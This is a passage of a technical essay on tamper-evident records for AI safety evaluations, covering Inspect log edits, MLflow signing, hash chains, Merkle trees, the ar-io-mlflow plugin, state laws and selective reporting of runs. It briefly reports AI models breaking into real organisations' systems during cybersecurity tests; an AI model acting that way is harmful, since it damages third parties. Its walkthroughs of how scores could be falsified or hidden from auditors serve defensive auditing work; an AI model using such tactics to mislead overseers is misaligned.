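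Token counts can also be too low. Inspect can save a model's answers on the local machine and reuse them, and the package does not count the reused answers. This is sensible for tracking costs, because the developer pays nothing for them, but less helpful to an auditor using token counts to check how much effort the test allowed. A reused answer might also come from older weights once served under the same name, so a safety evaluation should probably run with answer reuse turned off.

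The package's most useful feature for an auditor may be a function that compares two Inspect logs. It matches their samples by identifier and epoch, lists those that scored higher or lower, counts those missing from either log, and tests whether the overall difference is statistically significant. Sinha presents it as a way to compare model versions, but an auditor could also use it to compare a log the developer handed over in September with a copy from March, or with the auditor's own repeat of the test.

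### Edits to a finished log

Researchers sometimes have good reasons to change a score after a test. A grader may have rejected correct answers, or a broken server may have made some samples impossible to solve. Inspect supports such corrections, so its logs can be edited after the test ends.

UK AISI's *inspect log* lists a command that excludes samples in a finished log from its metrics, and another that scores them as empty attempts. Suppose the model solved 16 of the 50 hacking tasks and Smith applies one of these commands to ten of the tasks it solved. Excluding them changes the result to 6 out of 40, while scoring them as empty attempts changes it to 6 out of 50, the score the developer announced. An auditor would need the list of affected samples, the reason for changing each one, and the score before and after. The transcripts of those ten samples would resolve most disputes about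 the change, because they would show whether the server had really broken.

Someone can also edit an individual score. An Inspect code example on SkillsMP, a site that shares instructions for AI coding tools, records the new score with an author, a reason, and an explanation that the original grader had a bug. An auditor would want roughly this information, but the script that makes the edit supplies the author's name as ordinary text, so whoever runs it could enter a colleague's name. A digital signature on the edit would be better evidence of who made it.

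Software errors can cause these edits to be displayed incorrectly. UK AISI's release notes for Inspect describe a fix for edits that cleared a field but appeared as "UNCHANGED" when read back. With an affected version, an auditor could conclude that an edit had left a field alone when it had emptied it. The record should therefore include the version of Inspect as well as the versions of the test and the grader.

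According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, a program can also write a new header to an existing log without changing the samples. The header contains everything except the samples, including the model's name and the overall results. If Smith changed the 16 in the header to a 6, the 50 individual scores would still add up to 16, so auditors should always add up the scores themselves. If the log is in Amazon's cloud storage, the program can make the save fail if anyone else has changed the file since it was read. This stops two researchers from accidentally overwriting each other's work, but not a deliberate edit.

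Even a legitimate correction to a log changes its hash. The simplest solution is to save and hash the log as soon as the test ends, and to store any corrected version as a separate artifact that refers to the original. An auditor can then see both versions and judge whether the reason for the change is convincing.

### What the law requires

New York came close to requiring this kind of record. The New York State Senate's March 2025 text of the RAISE Act would have required large developers to record the specific tests and results behind any assessment of a frontier model, in enough detail for a third party to repeat the test. Developers would have had to keep the record for as long as the model was in service plus five years. They would have needed most of the fields in the first table to comply. The National Law Review reported that the requirement was still in the Act when the governor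 first signed it.

New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) then removed that provision by replacing the article that contained it. The new article takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with a frontier model and more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results when they deploy a model. If they redact a published document, they must keep the redacted information for five years, but this duty doesn't cover transcripts, settings or raw scores that were never in the document. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the change brought the Act closer to California's law, which requires identical transparency reports.

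The amended Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Penalties reach $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. If the developer announced a result of 6 and the state's attorney general suspected it was really 16, the transcripts would be the obvious evidence, but the Act would not have required the developer to keep them. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises developers to keep an "evidence file" with their evaluations, approvals and support for public statements. That seems sensible for an honest developer, since the file could help to prove good faith, but a developer with something to hide has an incentive not to keep one.

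The Act's definition of deployment also affects what "before release" means. A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation. Its own staff could therefore use the model for months before deployment. The Act treats such internal use as a possible source of catastrophic risk and requires large developers to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of that risk. A record should therefore contain both the date when extensive internal use began and the release date.

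New York may tighten its rules again. A bill described in PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* would require annual outside safety audits and make a senior officer certify a developer's filings, which would give that officer a personal reason to ask for better records.

Illinois's SB 315 became law in July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must check whether the developer complied with the Act and assess the developer's internal controls. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that developers must also publish their assessment summaries in a machine-readable format, so that others can verify claims about models more easily. An experiment tracker could produce these summaries almost automatically.

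The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the governor's signature, gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to work on the developer's premises and may restrict copying, removing materials and taking notes. The final report must describe the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed.

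Hashes would be particularly useful under these restrictions. An auditor who can't take away a hazardous transcript might still be allowed to leave with its hash, which reveals nothing useful about the contents. An auditor the following year could then check that the developer was showing the same file. If the developer forbids notes, it could publish the hash or deposit it with a third party.

The engrossed bill sets retention periods for the audit report and for redacted information, but not for the evaluation records. According to DLA Piper (2026), the signed law gives no state body an explicit right to see an unredacted audit report. An Illinois auditor may therefore have broad access to whatever the developer has kept, while the state sees only a redacted report. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI instead asks its signatories to document their model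 evaluations for the EU's AI Office.

### What auditors would want

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels that go further than either state's law. They recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and describe it as the peak of current practice. Auditors at this level rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly judge only a particular system. The second level, their near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art, gives auditors more non-public information and covers the whole company. The table of fields matters most at this second level, because an auditor can't reproduce a test without the exact weights, settings, tools and grader.

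At the fourth level, auditors should be able to rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider the third and fourth levels currently infeasible for technical and organisational reasons, and call for companies to pilot the methods.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures instead of merely confirming the company's, which is another reason to keep full transcripts. If an auditor decides that getting halfway through a hacking task should count as a warning sign, they may be able to rescore last year's test from the transcripts, but not from the score of 6 alone. Brundage and colleagues also ask for evidence that will never fit in an experiment tracker, such as staff interviews and records of how the company made decisions.

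The table compares these demands with what a tracker can supply.

| Demand | Tracker fields that help | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| New York: published summaries of assessments and results | Final scores and main settings | Developers need not keep the runs behind the summaries |
| New York's dropped duty: enough detail to repeat a test | Parameters, dataset, full Inspect log | The developer must add the weights hash, safeguards and grader version, and exempt the runs from clean-ups |
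| Illinois: machine-readable summaries | Metrics and parameters | A summary can be readable by software and still be wrong |
| Illinois: access to all reasonably necessary materials | Searchable runs, logs, transcripts | The auditor may be unable to keep copies, and can't see runs that nobody logged |
| Assurance level 1 | Whatever scores and settings the company shares | The auditor relies heavily on the company's word |
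| Assurance level 2: samples of logs, reproduced tests | Every field in the first table | The samples may not be representative |
| Assurance level 3: detailed logs with cryptographic provenance | Hashes of weights and logs | MLflow does not sign or chain its entries |
| Assurance level 4: tamper-evident logging across the company | The same hashes, for tracked runs only | Most of the company's systems are outside the tracker |

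## Capturing, signing and chaining a run

MLflow doesn't sign or chain its entries, so a developer that wants signed records has to add software to produce them. That software can run in the researcher's program, in the library that connects the program to the tracker, on the tracking server, or in the services that launch jobs and run the model. Where it runs determines which events it can record and who can switch it off.

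### Where to capture the record

The simplest option is a plugin that Smith's own program calls. It runs on the same machine as the test, so it can hash the transcript file before anyone uploads it. It can also record details that might never reach the tracker, such as the grader's version. But Smith can disable it by deleting one line of code.

MLflow can load some plugins automatically, so people don't have to remember to load them. According to MLflow's guide to plugins, a "run context provider" adds tags to new runs without any change to the researcher's code, so it could record the code version and the machine. Only runs opened with mlflow.start_run() get these tags, so a program can bypass them by opening runs with lower-level commands. MLflow doesn't protect tags, so a signature stored only in a tag is easy to remove.

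A company could instead give its researchers a replacement client library, in which the usual commands for logging a score or deleting a run also sign a record, so researchers wouldn't have to remember an extra step. The library would also capture deletions, which a plugin that runs once at the end of a test would miss. Smith could bypass it by installing the ordinary library or sending commands straight to the REST API, unless the company sets the server to refuse unsigned requests. Even then, her program could change a score before passing it to the library.

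Signing records on the tracking server puts the capture outside researchers' control. In MLflow, a company can do this by writing a tracking store plugin, which replaces the code that writes to the database. The plugin would handle every request to create, change or delete a run, whichever library sent it. It could add the time from the server's clock, so a run that Smith created today with a start time from last March would carry both dates. It could also save the old value of a tag before overwriting it. If programs upload files directly to cloud storage, the server never receives the transcripts, so a small plugin in the program still has to hash them. The server's administrators could switch the signing off or edit the database directly, but after a direct edit the database would no longer match the signed records.

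The service that launches jobs can record the user, the program, the hardware and the start time before any of the researcher's code runs. MLflow supports plugins for this, but only for jobs launched through its Projects feature, so a large developer would have to add this recording step to its own scheduler. A launch record contains no score and is mainly useful as a separate list of jobs to compare with the tracker.

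The service that runs the model can record each request and answer without relying on the test program. *AIR v1* (2026) proposes a signed receipt for each request that would link the model's identity to the hashes of the request and the response. Chueayen (2026), in *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions*, proposes a smaller receipt that a third party could check offline without trusting the issuer's systems. Both are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit, so neither is an agreed standard. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company is adding controls to the service that runs its models, to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

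Receipts could expose some false records that other signing software would accept. Suppose Smith's program discards the transcripts of ten successful attempts and logs a score of 6. A plugin, a replacement library and a tracking server would all sign the 6, but the model server's receipts would show ten conversations missing from the transcripts.

| Where the software runs | What it can record | Who can switch it off | What an auditor has to trust |
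|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's program | Local files, settings, scores | The researcher | The researcher's program and machine, and often the key on it |
| Replacement client library | Every command sent through it | The researcher, unless the server refuses unsigned requests | The researcher's program and machine |
| Tracking server | Every request from any client, with the server's own time | Server administrators | The administrators, and the scores that programs send |
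| Job launcher | User, program, hardware and times of each job | Infrastructure staff | That nobody starts jobs another way |
| Model server | The loaded weights, and every request and answer | Infrastructure staff | That nobody runs the weights elsewhere |

For most developers, the tracking server is probably the best place to sign, with a small plugin in the program to hash the files. Signing there covers every client and keeps the key away from the researcher whose result is in question. Receipts from the model server would be stronger evidence of what happened in a test, but they take more work and their formats are still drafts.

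### The signing steps

Suppose Smith's test is the third run in a new chain and the tracker has received the true score of 16. The record contains the fields an auditor needs. The signing software then takes six steps, where ‖ means joining two values end to end:

1. Put the record into a canonical form, meaning one fixed way of writing it: b3 = JCS(record 3).
2. Hash the result: h3 = SHA-256(b3).
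3. Add the previous hash: c3 = SHA-256(c2 ‖ h3). The chain starts from c0, which is 32 zero bytes.
4. Sign the new chain value: s3 = Ed25519(secret key, c3).
5. Store the record in the tracker with h3, c3 and s3, and keep a copy of all four elsewhere.
6. Anchor c3, or another hash that covers the record, somewhere the developer can't alter alone.

The first step is necessary because programs can write the same data in different ways:

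```
{"tasks_solved": 16.0, "operator": "j.smith"}
{"operator":"j.smith","tasks_solved":16}
```

These two lines mean the same thing but have different hashes. If Smith's program hashed the first line and an auditor's software produced the second, an unaltered record would fail the check. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (RFC 8785), by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, gives rules that prevent this. Software that follows them removes the spaces between items, sorts the names, writes each number in one fixed way and encodes the text as UTF-8. Both lines then become the second one.

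The rules cause some problems for machine learning. When training goes wrong, the loss often becomes "NaN", short for "not a number". JSON doesn't allow this value, and Rundgren and colleagues require the software to stop with an error if the data contains it. A failed run would then go unsigned unless the developer stored the value as text. Whole numbers above about 9 quadrillion (2⁵³) may lose their last digits, so two runs with different random seeds could appear to have the same seed. Rundgren and colleagues recommend storing such numbers as text too.

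The record should also contain a long random number. A transcript is too long to guess from its hash, but there are only 51 possible scores. Without the random number, an outsider who knew every other field could hash the record with each score and see which result matched the published hash.

The runs in a chain also need an order. A developer may finish hundreds of runs in the same minute, and if two of them are both appended to c2, the chain splits. A signing service on the tracking server can prevent this by queuing the runs.

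Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, analyses a similar design for fields such as clinical trials. Kao hashes each of an event's k fields separately, signs the list of hashes, and chains the results with the same formula as in step 3. The paper gives upper limits on an attacker's chance of success:

- The chance of producing two different histories that end in the same chain value is at most n times the chance of finding two inputs with the same hash, where n is the length of the longer history.
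- The chance of producing a valid signed item for an event that nobody signed is at most k times the chance of finding two inputs with the same hash, plus the chance of forging a signature.

Nobody has publicly found two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so both chances are negligible in practice. But the limit on forged items assumes the attacker doesn't have the secret key, and a dishonest developer has it and can sign anything. The limit on rewritten histories doesn't depend on a secret, so it still holds against a developer. An auditor can rely on it if they received the chain value before the developer had a reason to change the history.

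### A Merkle tree of eight runs

To check run 3 against the chain value after run 8, an auditor needs c2 and the hashes of runs 4 to 8, and the list gets longer with every later run. A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter.

Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, specify a suitable tree. They designed it for public logs of the certificates that identify websites, but note that the general mechanism would work for any data. Each run becomes a "leaf" at the bottom of the tree, and each node above combines the two below it:

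```
leaf:  L3  = SHA-256(00 ‖ b3)
node:  N34 = SHA-256(01 ‖ L3 ‖ L4)
```

The bytes 00 and 01 at the start keep leaves and nodes distinct, so nobody can pass off a node as a record. With eight runs, the tree looks like this:

```
                        root
                 /                \
           N1234                    N5678 *
          /     \                  /     \
     N12 *       N34            N56       N78
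     /  \       /   \          /  \      /  \
   L1    L2   L3     L4 *    L5    L6  L7    L8
```

To prove that run 3 is in the tree, the developer gives the auditor the record and the three hashes marked with an asterisk. The auditor computes L3 from the record, then combines it with L4 to get N34. Combining N34 with N12 gives N1234, and combining that with N5678 gives the root. If this root matches the anchored one, run 3 was in the tree when the developer anchored the root. Each hash is 32 bytes, so the proof is 96 bytes, and it doesn't reveal the contents of the other seven runs.

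Doubling the number of runs adds only one hash to the proof. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives a realistic number. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and discovered that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. A tree with that many runs would need at most 18 hashes per proof, or 576 bytes, because 141,006 lies between 2¹⁷ and 2¹⁸. (Anthropic later found that its search had missed some transcripts, but the total would have to pass 262,144 before any proof needed a nineteenth hash.)

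Checking the first of those runs through the chain would take about 4.5 megabytes of hashes, which isn't a large download either. The tree's bigger advantage is that the auditor can check one run without handling the entries for all the others.

An auditor can also check that the developer has only added to the tree. Suppose the auditor keeps the eight-run root and the developer later adds runs 9, 10 and 11. The developer supplies one hash covering the three new runs, and the auditor combines it with the old root. If the result matches the new root, the first eight runs are unchanged. In general, this check needs at most one more hash than the longest proof for a single run.

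These checks fail if the developer keeps two trees. It could give the regulator a root that includes Smith's run and the auditor a root that leaves it out, and each would see a consistent history. Laurie and colleagues warn that a log that shows different versions to different people can defeat their auditing method, so they treat the log operator as a trusted third party. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft that makes logging part of issuing website certificates, calls for other parties to check the log and add their own signatures, and lets them keep copies. For safety records, the regulator and the auditor could both sign each root, or the developer could publish it where everyone sees the same value.

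### Changing one score

Suppose the developer has signed all eight runs and anchored the root. Smith then changes the score in run 3 from 16 to 6. An auditor can make four checks:

- **Record:** does the record still match its stored hash, h3?
- **Signature:** is the signature valid for the chain value computed from h3?
- **Next link:** does run 4's chain value follow from run 3's?
- **Anchor:** does the Merkle proof for the record lead to the anchored root?

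The result depends on how much Smith changes.

| What Smith does | Record | Signature | Next link | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the score in the tracker | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Also replaces the stored hash | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Also signs run 3 again | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Also recomputes and signs runs 4 to 8 again | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
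| Does all of this before anyone anchors the root | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

An auditor who checks only the signature would miss the most obvious edit, because the old signature is still valid for the old hash. If Smith has the signing key and can edit the stored entries, only the anchor reliably exposes the change. Giving each team its own key would help, because she couldn't re-sign runs 4 to 8 if other teams had made them. But if she makes the change before the developer anchors the root, no check fails, so the developer should anchor soon after each run.

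Deleting runs from the end of the chain is even easier. If Smith removes runs 7 and 8, the first six still form a valid chain. The documentation of *arcaeon ledger*, a small project for hash-chained records, lists such deletions first among the things a hash chain can't reveal by itself, and recommends regularly giving the latest hash to a witness. An auditor who already held c8 would know that two runs were missing.

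### ar-io-mlflow

An open-source MLflow plugin called ar-io-mlflow carries out most of these steps. It anchors records to Arweave, a decentralised storage network designed to keep data permanently, through a network of access points called ar.io. In *I built ar-io-mlflow*, kemp describes the plugin as an early version and asks for feedback. Its main documentation, *ar.io MLflow plugin*, lists it as alpha. Most public information about the plugin comes from the project itself, so statements about its security are vendor claims until somebody independent has tested them.

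A researcher calls ario_mlflow.anchor() before the run closes. The plugin collects the run's parameters, metrics and file hashes into a payload, writes it in the RFC 8785 form and saves it in MLflow as payload.json. It then hashes the payload and creates a signed envelope of about 500 bytes. According to *Verifiable AI with ar.io*, the envelope contains some details of the event, the hash of the payload, the previous hash, the public key and the signature. Only the envelope goes to Arweave, so the scores and transcripts stay private.

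MLflow now holds the results twice, as ordinary entries and in payload.json. The plugin's verification command first checks that payload.json still matches the hash in the envelope. It then rebuilds the payload from the current parameters, metrics and file hashes in MLflow and compares it with payload.json. If an administrator used SQL to change the number of attempts from 9 to 1, payload.json would still contain the 9. If the administrator changed payload.json as well, it would no longer match the hash in the envelope.

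This comparison should also catch Smith if she logs a 6 on top of the 16 after the run is anchored, because MLflow would return the 6 as the current value. If she logged the 6 before anchoring, the payload would probably contain only the 6, and every check would pass. Any signed safety record should therefore include the full metric history.

*ar.io MLflow plugin* also gives a recipe for auditors who don't want to install the plugin:

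1. Download the envelope from any ar.io access point, using its transaction number.
2. Remove the signature from the envelope, put the rest into the RFC 8785 form, and check the signature against the public key.
3. Download payload.json from MLflow, hash it and compare the result with the hash in the envelope.
4. If necessary, follow the previous hash back to the earlier envelope and repeat.

An auditor can follow the recipe in any programming language that has the three standard methods, even if the plugin is no longer available. However, the recipe leaves out the comparison with MLflow's current entries. An auditor who follows it exactly would confirm that payload.json is original but wouldn't notice if the tracker now displayed a different score, so they should add that comparison as a fifth step.

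The auditor also needs a reliable source for the transaction number. The plugin stores it in an MLflow tag, so Smith could probably change the record, anchor it again and point the tag to the new envelope. The old envelope would still be on Arweave, but an auditor who started from the tag wouldn't find it. It would be safer for the developer to send the auditor each transaction number on the day of the run.

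### Weak points in the plugin

The plugin's documentation is fairly open about its limits, and says that the default settings favour easy evaluation over secure production use.

By default, the plugin creates the signing key on the user's own machine. The public key is inside the envelope, so a valid signature proves only that somebody had the matching secret key. Anyone could create a new key, sign a false record, and pass this check. An auditor therefore needs a separate list of which keys belong to whom, and the company should issue those keys itself. *Training Provenance*, the plugin's guide to anchoring runs, recommends an explicit signing key for companies that want to control when keys change. It also recommends a dedicated wallet for each environment. The wallet is a second key, which identifies the uploader to Arweave.

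If the upload to Arweave fails, the run still succeeds. The plugin signs the envelope locally and sets the run's status to "signed", with no transaction number. This record offers little protection against whoever holds the key, because they can change the results and sign them again. Smith could also cause the failure deliberately by blocking her machine's connection to Arweave. The vendor advises companies to monitor runs with this status, and an auditor should ask for a list of them. Whether a run should stop instead depends mainly on cost.

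The plugin's one strict check is its VerifiedModel wrapper, which hashes a model's files again before loading them and does not load the model if they have changed. This could stop somebody from swapping the weights between a test and the release, if the release system uses the wrapper.

Some entries start a new chain instead of continuing the old one. The plugin records a model's registration in the background, and *Model and Decision Proofs* warns that early predictions may link to "GENESIS", the label for the start of a chain, if the model is loaded before registration has finished. The main documentation says that this affects the first few predictions. But it also says that the plugin reads the registration number only once, when it loads the model, so the problem could last until someone reloads the model. An auditor who finds a new chain can't easily tell whether this delay caused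 it or somebody hid earlier entries.

The chains also suit training better than evaluation. The plugin keeps one training chain for each registered model and stores the latest hash as a tag on that model. A safety test usually doesn't register a model, so it may have no chain to join. The plugin also looks for a logged model when it decides which files to hash, so Smith's team would need to confirm that it hashed the transcripts. Even in training, two runs that finish together could both link to the same entry.

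The plugin's previous hash also differs from the formula in step 3 because it covers only the earlier payload, whereas c3 depends on the entire chain before it. Unless the payload also contains the earlier link, someone with the key could sign a new envelope for run 2 that marks that run as the start of the chain, and run 3 would still link correctly to the new envelope. The original envelope on Arweave would reveal the substitution, but only to someone who knew where to find it.

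A company can ask the operator of an ar.io access point to check an envelope independently and sign the result. *Operator Attestations* describes three levels of checking: the envelope exists on Arweave, its contents match a hash, and its signature is valid. But another of the vendor's pages, *Claims, Proofs, and Accountability*, points out that a malicious operator can make false statements, and that a signature makes the operator accountable for a statement but doesn't make it true. An auditor who can follow the four-step recipe gains little from these attestations.

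kemp's announcement describes the plugin as "tamper-proof", but the records are only tamper-evident. The documentation also says that auditors can verify a model "long after your MLflow server is gone". The envelope might survive, but the payload is in MLflow, and a 500-byte envelope can't show what the score was. *Training Provenance* accordingly tells users to back up their MLflow files separately.

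### Correcting an honest mistake

Suppose Smith discovers a week later that task 31 accidentally printed its own answer, so the model fairly solved only 15 tasks. If she edits the signed record, it will look like tampering. She should add a new entry that supersedes it, which might look like this (the values are invented):

```json
{"type": "correction",
 "supersedes": "5e20c9...",
 "field": "tasks_solved",
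 "old_value": 16,
 "new_value": 15,
 "reason": "Task 31 printed its own answer",
 "author": "j.smith",
 "approved_by": "a.khan"}
```

The signing software treats the correction like any other record and adds it to the end of the chain. The "supersedes" field contains the original record's hash instead of its run identifier, because the identifier would stay the same if somebody changed the record's contents. If the correction is wrong, Smith can supersede it with another. The tracker can display 15 by default, as long as it also shows that a correction exists and links to the original.

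A second person should sign corrections to safety evaluations, especially those that move a score across the threshold. An auditor can then look at the corrections as a group. If 29 of a developer's 30 corrections in a year lowered a dangerous-capability score, the auditor should read the transcripts behind them, even if each reason sounds sensible on its own.

The same method works for material the developer has to delete. A transcript might contain somebody's personal data or, after a test like the ones Anthropic investigated, a real company's passwords. The chain contains only hashes, so the developer can destroy the file and add an entry explaining why, and the remaining entries will still verify. The auditor can't check a transcript after it is deleted, so the developer should ideally let them see it, or a redacted copy, first.

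### Keeping the records themselves

An anchored hash shows that the developer committed to something on a certain date, but it is of limited use if the hashed record is gone. If Smith deletes the transcripts, nobody can recover them from the hash. Immutable storage would stop her from deleting them.

It needs signatures just as much, because an outsider often can't verify that the developer switched the protection on. An anchored hash lets the auditor check that the stored file is the one the developer committed to in March. A developer should therefore store the canonical record, full log and transcripts there as soon as the test ends, and compute the hashes from those copies.

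MLflow's ordinary database can't be immutable, because the tracker constantly updates it, but the artifact store can. With an immutable artifact store, an administrator who ran MLflow's clean-up command would remove the transcripts' entries from the database but not the transcripts themselves. MLflow's guide to plugins describes a weaker protection for companies that keep artifacts in JFrog Artifactory, a commercial file store, where a setting makes MLflow skip the files when it permanently removes deleted runs. This would prevent accidental deletion, but an administrator can turn the setting off.

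The retention period should begin when the company releases the model, and restart if the company extends the model's life. Otherwise, a file stored for two years from the date of the test could expire while customers are still using the model.

### Anchoring at fixed intervals

Publishing a hash for every run would let competitors see how much work a developer was doing. They could spot a burst of tests before a release, or learn from the hours without runs how much the work depended on staff being awake. The ar-io-mlflow plugin has this problem because it uploads a separate envelope containing the public key for each event. Anyone who knows a team's key could probably count its anchored runs.

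The developer can avoid this by anchoring one value at a fixed interval, such as every hour, whether or not anything has happened. The value could be:

```
anchor = SHA-256(root ‖ number of runs ‖ time ‖ random number)
```

All the anchors have the same length, and the random number and the time make each one look new, so an hour with no runs looks the same as an hour with 500. Kao makes a similar point about audit logs, where a larger record can reveal that an event involved medical images or long clinical notes. The developer keeps the four inputs and gives them to the auditor, who can recompute the anchor and then check individual runs against the root.

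Merkle proofs can still reveal roughly how many runs the developer logged if outsiders see them. A proof with 18 hashes, for example, means the tree contains more than 131,072 runs. To hide this, the developer could fill the tree with hashes of random data up to a fixed size, such as 2²⁰ leaves. Every proof would then contain 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, and would reveal only that the developer had no more than about a million runs. The auditor would need to know which leaves were fillers, since a developer could otherwise pass off an embarrassing run as one of them.

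The interval also determines how long after signing a record Smith could rewrite a result without any check failing. With hourly anchors she has at most an hour, but with weekly anchors she might have until after the company meets to decide whether to release the model. An hour seems reasonable for safety evaluations, because an anchor is only 32 bytes however many runs it covers. A developer that wanted a shorter window could privately send each signed entry to its auditor immediately and keep the hourly anchor for everyone else.

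## Finding runs that are missing from the record

An auditor who checks every signature, link and anchor in a developer's chain can still reach the wrong conclusion, because those checks cannot detect runs that nobody entered. If Smith runs the hacking test ten times and enters only the lowest score, the chain contains one genuine entry and passes every check. But it lacks completeness, which requires the record to contain every run that should be in it.

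The developer first needs a rule for which runs the record should include. The rule might require every run of a safety test on any checkpoint of a model the developer may release, including trial runs and runs that crashed or that somebody stopped. Without such a rule, Smith can say the other nine runs were practice, and the auditor has no grounds to disagree.

### How leaving out runs changes a result

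Suppose the developer switches to a larger test of 100 hacking tasks and calls a model dangerous if it solves at least 15% of them. Each run draws its tasks independently. The model's true success rate is 20%, which is over the threshold, but its score varies by chance from run to run, with an average of 20 and a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4.

The chance that one run produces a score of 14 or fewer is a sum of binomial probabilities:

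```
P(14 or fewer) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(100−k)   for k = 0 to 14
               ≈ 0.08
```

A developer that honestly runs the test once therefore has about an 8% chance of clearing a dangerous model. With ten independent runs, the chance that at least one falls below the threshold is 1 − (1 − 0.08)¹⁰, or about 57%.

| Number of runs | Chance that at least one scores 14 or fewer |
|---|---|
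| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 34% |
| 10 | 57% |
| 20 | 81% |

If the developer reports only the lowest-scoring run, it might announce "14 out of 100, below our threshold". The score and transcripts would be real, but an auditor who saw all ten runs would find about 200 solved tasks out of 1,000, with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, and could be confident that the true rate was above 15%.

Knowing only the number of runs would also help. If a model has a 20% success rate, the lowest of ten scores is typically about 14%, so a score of 14% picked from ten runs gives no reassurance that the true rate is below 20%.

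These figures assume that the runs are independent. If every run used the same 100 tasks and the model nearly always solved the same ones, the scores would hardly differ, and Smith would have little to choose from. But she could deliberately create larger differences by changing the system prompt or the limit on answer length between runs.

### Selective reporting on Chatbot Arena

The best-measured example of this practice comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers to their question. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers could test many private variants of a model and publish only the best result. Between January and March 2025, they traced 27 private variants to Meta, just before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Meta had 43 including those on the separate leaderboard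 for vision models.

To see how much a developer could gain by picking the best of several submissions, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Their simulation of picking the best of many variants is less convincing because they put the gain at about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another, although the gain should grow with the number of variants.

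Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the simulation's results depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ. Its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this gain shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. It also pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference between them was noise. That is true, but picking the best of several noisy scores tends to raise the reported score even when the models are identical.

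The point about new votes is stronger. Users keep voting on a model after its release, so new votes gradually correct a lucky score. Safety tests usually lack this correction because the developer announces one score and does not repeat the test. The closest equivalent would be for the developer to choose its final model and settings, run the test once more, and publish that score whatever it is.

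Arena also said that any developer may test as many variants as Arena's system has room for, and that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024. The blogger Simon Willison complained that Arena's first response didn't address unpublished scores. In his view, withholding scores rewards developers for gaming the leaderboard and hides useful information. Arena has since said that if a developer tested more than 10 models in parallel, it will label the developer's score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants.

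Some of the paper's researchers work for Cohere, a competitor of the companies they criticise, and they disclose this. The researchers never saw the private variants' scores, so they can't say how much Meta gained. But they could count the variants, because the tests ran on a third party's website, where they could collect a sample of the votes. Outsiders can't observe tests on a developer's own servers this way, so the developer has to produce records that let them count the runs.

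### Signing the start of a run

The ar-io-mlflow plugin signs a run when the researcher calls its anchor command, normally near the end. By then Smith may know the score, and she can decide not to call it. It would be safer for the signing service to sign one entry when a run opens and another when it ends. The first might look like this (the values are invented):

```json
{"type": "start",
 "run_number": 7,
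 "weights_manifest": "c41e7b...",
 "test": "hacking-100",
 "planned_tasks": 100,
 "job_id": "884213",
 "operator": "j.smith",
 "time": "2026-03-09T09:14:05Z"}
```

The end entry contains the hash of the start entry, the score, and whether the run finished, failed or stopped early. An auditor can list the start entries that have no matching end entry and ask what happened to those runs. This would expose a researcher who sees the score rising and kills the run at task 60.

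The start entry has to reach somebody outside the developer's control before Smith can know the score. Hourly anchors are frequent enough for long tests. Anthropic found that each model had worked for between 10 and 34 hours in the runs where its models broke into real companies' systems. A ten-minute test could start and finish between two anchors, so for short tests the signing service should send start entries straight to the auditor. Alternatively, the model server could refuse any evaluation request without a signed start entry, which would also block runs that Smith never meant to record.

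### Numbering the runs

MLflow's run identifiers are random, so a missing run leaves no gap. A signing service could number runs consecutively, with a separate count for each combination of model and test. If the announced score comes from the seventh run of the hacking test on a model, the auditor can ask for the six before it and any after it. The developer could also publish the count with the score, such as "run 7 of 9". If each hourly anchor includes the total number of runs, the developer can't reduce the total later without failing a check.

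The service should issue the run numbers, since a researcher's program could reuse one. Some gaps will be harmless, because databases often skip a number when a request fails halfway. The service should record each skipped number as void and give the reason.

Smith could restart the count by renaming the test or replacing one of its tasks, because the service would treat the changed version as a new test. Auditors should therefore group tests by the tasks they share and ignore the names.

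### Declaring the test beforehand

Even with a complete list of runs, the developer could decide afterwards what counts as a pass. If the ten runs average 20, it could raise the threshold to 21, or switch to a metric that gives less weight to the hardest tasks. To rule this out, the developer can write down the metric, threshold and dataset before the first run, hash the file, and anchor the hash.

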